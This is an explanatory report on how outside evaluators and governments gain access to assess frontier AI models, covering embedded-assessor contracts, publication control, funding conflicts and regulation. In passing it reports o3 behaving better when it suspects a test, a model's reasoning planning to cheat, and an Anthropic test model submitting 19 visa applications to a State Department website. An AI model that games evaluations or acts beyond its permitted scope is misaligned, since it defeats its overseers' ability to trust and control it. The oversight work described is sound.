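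**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will study OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one only for internal use, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They can also review selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's arguments for a model's safety. They can use some of their own tools and tests.

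Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

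Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the programme focuses on training and internal use. If an internal model misbehaves in a way that released models do not, the committee will learn about it from the unredacted report, but the public will not. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

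Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers embedded at OpenAI will monitor training runs and help debug them. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but a team that helps OpenAI fix its models is less independent when it evaluates them.

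OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. During a cooling-off period, someone who has seen confidential material usually has to wait before taking a job where they could misuse it. This is especially relevant to METR, which is due to work with both developers on some of their most sensitive systems.

### The terms side by side

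| Choice | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | METR uses internal tools much as the company's risk assessment teams do | Varies by assessor, from prompts with raw chain of thought to Goodfire's analysis of model internals |
| Model version | METR can assess Anthropic's advanced models and is not tied to a single training run | Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models; METR gets checkpoints from one run; Transluce gets a handful of models |
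| Information | METR gets internal records and informal contact with staff; customer data, privileged papers and at least some architecture details are restricted | Material relevant to each assignment; Apollo can speak only to approved staff unless OpenAI agrees |
| Time | METR's team had access by October 15 | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Place of work | Office space and company hardware for METR | On site, in a secure environment |
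| Right to publish | METR needs no approval and can publicly dispute narrow redactions; SecureBio needs approval | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, subject to redactions; Apollo may need formal company statements; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is much closer to the September pledges than anything OpenAI has announced. But only METR has these terms, so the comparison makes Anthropic as a whole look better than it is. SecureBio has weaker publication rights than Apollo or Transluce, and Anthropic could keep most future partners in its lower tiers.

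An advantage of narrow assignments is that they are easier to complete. Four months may be enough to examine most of the evidence for four claims about a few models, and in that case a finding of no subversion would be informative. A team free to look anywhere in a company could spend the same time without finishing any one subject. But both the scope and the access depend on OpenAI's agreement, so a narrow assessment is likely to miss a problem that the company did not think of or did not want to include.

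### Narrow scopes and small teams

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none had access to the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Old messages are valuable evidence because employees usually didn't write them for an evaluator. They may show that a safety researcher objected to a decision that looks unanimous in the formal record.

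Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo itself says that a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including the data and records it would need if a developer tried to hide something. Apollo still calls its pilot an ambitious first step, and stresses that OpenAI lets it explain the limits of its work publicly.

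Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally.

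The lack of standards is a reasonable explanation for starting with pilots and for the differences between the four agreements. It explains little of the gap between those agreements and Altman's pledge, because he chose the standard of employee-like access himself.

Critics of Anthropic's programme have focused on its size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and test results, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose methods draw on decades of experience. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, saying that companies rarely give outsiders such access voluntarily and that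 he hoped others would follow.

Six people are a lot by the standards of earlier work. Six people working full time for four months, as Apollo's team might, would have about 520 working days between them. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI had at most 18 working days on site. But that one incident produced far more text than the three could read, so Krell is surely right that six people can't review everything a developer does.

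Embedded evaluators could have AI agents do much of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but would still have to check the agents' work. They can also choose a few areas and sample them thoroughly. METR's findings should then be good evidence about those areas, but readers shouldn't be reassured by a lack of findings about the rest of Anthropic.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

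In the weeks after Anthropic announced its programme, METR published reviews of two sections of the company's August 2026 risk report. The first review, on October 20, covered "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", and the second, on November 5, covered "Risks from automated R&D" (research and development). With SecureBio reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, outside reviewers have divided much of the report by expertise.

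METR had reviewed an earlier version of the R&D section in May, before METR had employee-level access. Anthropic gave it non-public material for that review, and METR also drew on confidential information from a previous one. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. It also cited its own earlier research showing how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

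The question behind the R&D section is how much AI speeds up the development of new AI. Outside testers can measure how well a model writes code, but the effect on a company depends on how its people work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes coding ten times as fast. If coding takes up 40% of the work of developing the next model, the speed of the whole project increases by a factor of

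1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6.

If coding takes up 80% of the work, the factor is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6.

The same model with the same test score could therefore have very different effects at two companies. To find out which case applies, an evaluator needs to know what tasks staff give the model, how often they have to correct its work and what else delays projects. A survey could collect this information, but someone inside the company could also check the answers against project records.

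The November review drew attention well beyond specialists. NPR cites it as a report about Anthropic using AI to significantly speed up model development, and says it raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI autonomously builds more powerful AI. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. An outsider who tested only Claude might have predicted a large speed-up, but could not have established that Anthropic was achieving one.

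Outside testers face a different obstacle with the subject of the October review. They can simulate a high-stakes setting, but the model may behave better if it suspects a test, as o3 did. An evaluator with access to a company's internal records can instead examine what the model did during real work and which of its actions the company's monitoring would have caught.

Neither review is proof that embedding works. METR lists both as external reviews, like the one from May. The October review appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so much of the work could have been done before the announcement. The May review shows that a team without employee-level access can find serious weaknesses in a company's argument if it sees the confidential evidence. Employee-level access should add most when that evidence is inadequate, as METR thought Anthropic's survey was, because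 evaluators can then collect better evidence themselves.

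## Who decides what is published, and who pays?

METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 and still got much deeper access in October. Evaluators can't count on such a response, because where access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can leave the evaluator out when it tests the next model, without having to dispute the findings.

Evaluators who depend on a developer for future access have a reason to soften what they write. Suppose an evaluator hopes to test ten more of a developer's models and thinks one harsh sentence would raise its risk of losing that access by 10 percentage points. By including the sentence, it would lose an average of 10 × 0.1 = 1 future evaluation. Even an honest evaluator may leave the sentence out, without readers knowing, if the main conclusion stands without it.

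Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, a quarter of the time often necessary under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. SecureBio reduced the scope of its test and then got only four days. The public knows this because evaluators who adopt AEF-1 disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

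Criticizing a developer doesn't always end an evaluator's access. OpenAI arranged new assessments with METR after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and a developer that dropped it would face awkward questions, which gives it more protection than a small evaluator has.

### The negotiations over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people told Reuters anonymously that both companies then sought significant control over publication in contract talks, and that they still wanted strict editorial control as of October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed, according to one person familiar with the matter.

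Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

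Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story, because the right to approve reports is editorial control, even if it applies only to newcomers. Under the final terms, Anthropic kept that right for its lowest tier, while OpenAI's assessors mostly got control of their conclusions, subject to redactions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described a stricter policy a year earlier, under which outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts can improve a report, but a developer with a right of approval also makes the final decision on what counts as accurate.

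The post includes illustrative excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. One lets evaluators use their work in non-commercial research publications if OpenAI approves the text in writing first. The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to include the evaluator's own work, the terms of the contract, and unreleased models and their outputs. Each version or snapshot of a model counts separately. Under a literal reading, an evaluator that had tested an early checkpoint would need permission to publish the results even after a later version went on sale. If OpenAI abandoned a model because of what an evaluator found, the public might not find out.

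The terms in another excerpt are less strict. Most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and research results from generally available models are exempt.

OpenAI lists METR's GPT-5 report among the publications it reviewed. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR's redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

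### When a trade secret is also evidence

The developers' best argument for controlling publication is that it can expose their intellectual property. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an extract from a model's reasoning in which it plans to cheat is evidence of misbehaviour, but a rival could also train its own model on such extracts. Readers also need to know whether training penalised a model for writing about deception, but the answer reveals part of the training method.

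Developers also worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations and not just individuals, METR could not work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at once.

Evidence in an evaluation report can reveal a developer's secrets. This justifies redactions, but it is a poor reason to give the developer control over the whole text. A developer can protect a training method by removing the paragraph that describes it, without deciding whether the evaluator calls the risk high or low.

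Some evaluators also restrict their own comments. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes part of its policy for staff, which bars them from using non-public information to comment on developers. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. This is sensible because a careless comparison by someone who has seen unreleased models could give away a secret. But it means the outsiders who know most about a company often can't contradict its public claims.

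*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Most of the contracts described above instead keep information confidential unless the developer agrees to release it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

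METR designed a compromise for its Frontier Risk Report on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The pilot worked as follows:

1. After testing each company's internal models and studying its confidential information, METR wrote the company a private report.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could redact or anonymise the rest. Until it had approved something for publication, it could leave the pilot without the public knowing.
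3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The draft was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits in response to comments.

METR calls its freedom to publish without approval a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers who can't see the missing material at least learn whether METR thinks it matters. But METR acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement, and that the report doesn't note the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

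METR is unusually open about how its need for good relationships with developers affected its work. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weakly supported claim is ordinary caution, but readers lose more when a report avoids comparisons, since a customer or legislator may want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

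### What a silent exit hides

Some invented figures show how much information a silent exit can hide. Of 100 developers that join an assessment, 30 have a serious problem. Half of these withdraw when they see what the evaluator has found. Only 10% of the others withdraw, perhaps because they are short of staff.

| | Withdraw | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| No serious problem | 7 | 63 | 70 |
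| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

If the evaluator discloses that a particular developer withdrew, the probability that this developer has a serious problem rises from 30% to 15/22, or about 68%. If the withdrawal stays hidden, the public learns nothing, because it can't distinguish this developer from one that never joined.

The published results also make the industry look safer than it is. Of the 78 developers that stayed, 15 (about 19%) have a serious problem, compared with 30% of those that joined.

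However, if withdrawals were disclosed, a company that feared a bad result might never join, and even one with nothing to hide might not want to explain a withdrawal. Allowing undisclosed withdrawals is therefore reasonable when companies need persuading to try a new process, but hard to justify once assessments are routine.

As a compromise, the evaluator could publish the number of withdrawals without naming the companies. In the example, readers would learn that each unnamed company had a 68% chance of having a serious problem. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one had left.

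### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money as well as access has two reasons to please it. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out paying for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is critical.

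CNBC (2026) quotes two people who worry that evaluators' financial interests could influence their findings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, thinks evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

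| Source of funding | Main advantage | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The company that needs the test pays for it | The developer can hire someone else next time |
| Free use of the developer's models | Small organisations can run expensive tests | The developer can limit or end it |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator needs no money from the company it tests | Donors can stop giving, and may have views of their own about AI |
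| A levy or pooled fund | No single developer can cut off a critic's income | Whoever runs the fund chooses the evaluators |

METR relies mainly on philanthropy. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work, part of a $38 million project with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its contributions totalled $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the $71 million because donors may pay their commitments over several years.

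METR takes no money from AI companies and rejects donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so $71 million would pay for more than 100. METR therefore still depends on developers, but mostly for access and computing power. It acknowledged in a report quoted by NPR that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use for the Hugging Face investigation alone. METR could use donations to pay for public models, but not for access to unreleased ones.

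Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic said this was because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluators, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Suppose five developers contribute equally to a fund that pays all of an evaluator's costs. If one leaves over a critical report, the evaluator loses 20% of its income. It would lose all of its income if that developer were its only client, and none if contributions were compulsory. Even with compulsory contributions, the developer could refuse access unless the law also required audits.

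### Conflicts of interest besides money

Accenture has a conflict of interest beyond its fee. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, and it helps promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. A serious fault in Claude could therefore hurt another part of Accenture's business. NPR reports that the press releases announcing the evaluation partnership did not mention this potential conflict.

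OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors it chose in November, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. A company that could one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Some conflicts of interest are personal. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances the skills a project needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers.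 Banning all such ties would therefore exclude many of the people best able to do the work, so disclosure is more practical.

### The evaluators' open letter

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories want evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't appear to meet this last condition.

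Shared conditions could give evaluators some of the bargaining power they lack individually. If every competent evaluator refused to work without control of its findings, a developer could not avoid this by hiring a more compliant one. But the letter can't stop an evaluator from accepting worse terms. Accenture could accept them more easily than a nonprofit whose reputation depends on its independence.

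### The dismissals at OpenAI

Protection from retaliation also matters for a developer's employees, because evaluators rely on them to explain records and point out problems. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation.

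The former employees and OpenAI disagree about why they were fired. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

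OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. It told NPR that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In its full statement, published in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI describes a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three mentioned in their public letter and denies ever firing anyone for raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment.

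Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it may have legal or ethical reasons not to. The three former employees have an obvious interest in being believed, though they have given more detail than the company. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken staff.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking, whatever the true reason for them. CNBC reports that Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to honour its promise to embed evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

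OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, so its later actions are better evidence. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it had not done so by November, when it named METR as one of its assessors. However, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with unapproved staff, which is unlikely to reassure a nervous employee.

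### Researchers without a contract

Researchers who test public models through ordinary accounts don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they do have to accept its terms of service, which may prohibit the tests they want to run. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The developers' policies did not, for example, let researchers try to bypass a model's safeguards to assess threats to US national security.

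Companies often enforce these terms opaquely and offer no formal way to appeal a suspension, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*. The prospect of suspension can deter researchers who need the same account for other work.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test AI models in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which introduced the letter, describes legal protection that would cover the threat of a lawsuit and technical protection against obstacles such as account suspensions. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar promises from companies, established rules for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

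Good faith is hard to judge because distillation can look like safety testing. A safe harbour could require researchers to register their projects in advance and report serious flaws to the developer before publishing them. If the developer alone judged good faith, it could still ban a critic, so an independent body would have to hear appeals.

Under a safe harbour, these researchers could repeat some of a contracted evaluator's tests on the public version of a model and publish whatever they found. They would still not get access to unreleased models, raw reasoning or internal records.

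## What can governments obtain that private evaluators cannot?

Even a prominent private evaluator such as METR needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A government can pass a law that removes this requirement. It can also draw on classified weapons research, and it has secure buildings and computer networks for handling secret information. Each of these advantages affects negotiations over access, though not always in the evaluator's favour.

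### What a state brings to the bargain

Classified knowledge is most useful for grading dangerous answers. Suppose building a certain weapon takes ten difficult steps, and the open literature explains seven. A private evaluator can check a model's advice on those seven. If the model also gives confident instructions for the other three, the evaluator can't tell whether they would work. A government expert might find that the instructions for all three are wrong, which would make the model much less dangerous than it looks, or that they include something the government has kept secret for decades.

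A developer can't get this assessment anywhere else, so it has a reason to give a government access that it would refuse a private evaluator. But it has to accept a result it can't fully check, because the government won't show it the test.

Anthropic accepted terms of this kind from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Starting in 2024, NNSA tested in a classified setting whether Claude could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. NNSA did not share its classified knowledge, but it gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a filter and tested it on synthetic conversations. Such tests can show that the filter follows the list, but only people with NNSA's knowledge can judge whether the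 list includes the indicators that matter.

Testing a model on a classified network prevents the developer from recording the questions, as it can when they arrive through its own API. But the developer then has to let the weights leave its servers. A government facility is probably better guarded than a nonprofit's cloud account, yet it is still another place where a hostile state could steal the weights. Most of the developer's engineers also lack security clearance, so they can't easily help if a tool fails or the model underperforms.

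A government with the power to compel access can stop a developer from walking away. In the earlier example of a silent exit, a law requiring every developer to stay would raise the published rate of serious problems from 19% to the true rate of 30%. An evaluator could also publish harsh criticism without worrying about losing access to the next model.

A developer acting under a legal order may hand over only what the order lists. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI invited the investigators back after finding that their transcripts were incomplete. I doubt that a company preparing for a court case would have done the same.

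Governments can also block access. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

### The agreements with AISI and CAISI

The best-known government institutes don't use compulsion. UK AISI depends on developers' consent, although it routinely tests models before their release. From its early evaluations, it concluded that good testing requires:

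- a helpful-only version alongside the version that the developer plans to release
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off
- permission to fine-tune the model
- regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best
- the results of the developer's own tests, which AISI uses to calibrate its own
- enough time to check its findings and report them before the release

AISI also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but thought it was still an open question how similar the two models must be. It wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, and a way to tell them enough to fix a problem without revealing its full methods.

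METR or Apollo Research could have written almost the same list. AISI's difficulty with findings that touch on national security is more particular to governments. The developer may need the details of such a finding to fix its model, but those details could be sensitive, and AISI was still working out how to disclose them.

In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the government's testing centre since 2024. On May 5, 2026, the centre, then called CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among these five companies. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

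The agreements let the government test models before and after their release. According to CAISI, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Its announcement mentions sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements, but not public reports.

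A separate system of voluntary review is even harder to assess from outside. President Trump ordered it in June (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On August 3 the White House said it had finalised the framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

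That month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also intervened in the British agreements, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

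AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. But that access now depends on the consent of a foreign government as well as the developers.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, including a duty to evaluate them. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

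Signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need relevant expertise and good security and must agree to protect confidential information. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty.

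The Code requires "adequate" access, information and time. Its examples of access include activations, gradients, logits, the chain of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards, but developers must provide these only as appropriate, so they can argue that a particular test doesn't need them. The 20 business days are also an example of adequate time, not a fixed minimum. The Code has a firmer rule on evaluators' confidentiality, which bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission.

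It also contains something close to the safe harbour that independent researchers asked for in 2024. After a release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone.

The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

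Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

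A company that refuses a request from the European Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, a much stronger incentive to cooperate than any METR can offer. But the Commission has to state its reasons and set a deadline for each request, so these requests suit an investigation better than a quick test in the last week before a release.

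### American laws, bills and promises

The nearest American equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

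The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), which has promoted this model for years, argues that the model lets verifiers improve their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law. The risk of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to be strict, but if developers choose and pay the verifier, it also has a reason to be lenient. The balance will depend on how closely the government checks its work. Fathom also wants the bill to let the government press companies to close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

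OpenAI supports a bill that would require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In mid-September the bill was still in a House committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill is part of a package that would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so a weak federal audit could leave the public with less protection than the states had promised.

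California's existing law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any. Two Californian bills from 2025 tried to increase the supply of trustworthy auditors. Under SB 813, as introduced, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify models. Developers wouldn't be penalised for lacking a certificate, but those with one would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help developers find auditors, but would give auditors no right of access.

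The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, has no legal force. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. By November, the administration had not explained how it would oversee compliance, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*.

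| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What access the evaluator can count on | Who sees or oversees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements | AISI does the testing | Nothing by law; often early access | The government and the developer; AISI publishes some findings |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI does the testing | Nothing by law; often models with reduced safeguards | The government and the developer |
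| EU Code of Practice | The developer, among qualified outsiders | "Adequate" access, information and time | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | The Commission, which can appoint experts | Whatever the Commission lawfully requests, including source code | The Commission, under confidentiality rules |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably the developer, among licensed verifiers | A compulsory independent review | The government oversees the verifiers |
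| White House Accord | The developer | Nothing specified | A committee of the developer's board |

The US government has since taken a harder line on incidents. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting and fixing them is a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which found no mention of monitoring or penalties. The same article describes an incident that few evaluators would have found by testing a model. The State Department learned from Anthropic that one of the company's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the department's website in August, and another in May.

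### Political direction and capture

A government institute may soften a report to please a minister or president, just as a private evaluator may do so to please a developer. This concern has recently arisen at the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

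Its leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

Burns's case shows how hard it is to guard against both industry and political influence. A director from a frontier developer may favour former colleagues, which is a common route to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But most people with the right expertise have worked for a developer, and a government that can dismiss directors for their past employment can also do so for an unwelcome finding. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, which seems a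 more sensible safeguard than excluding him.

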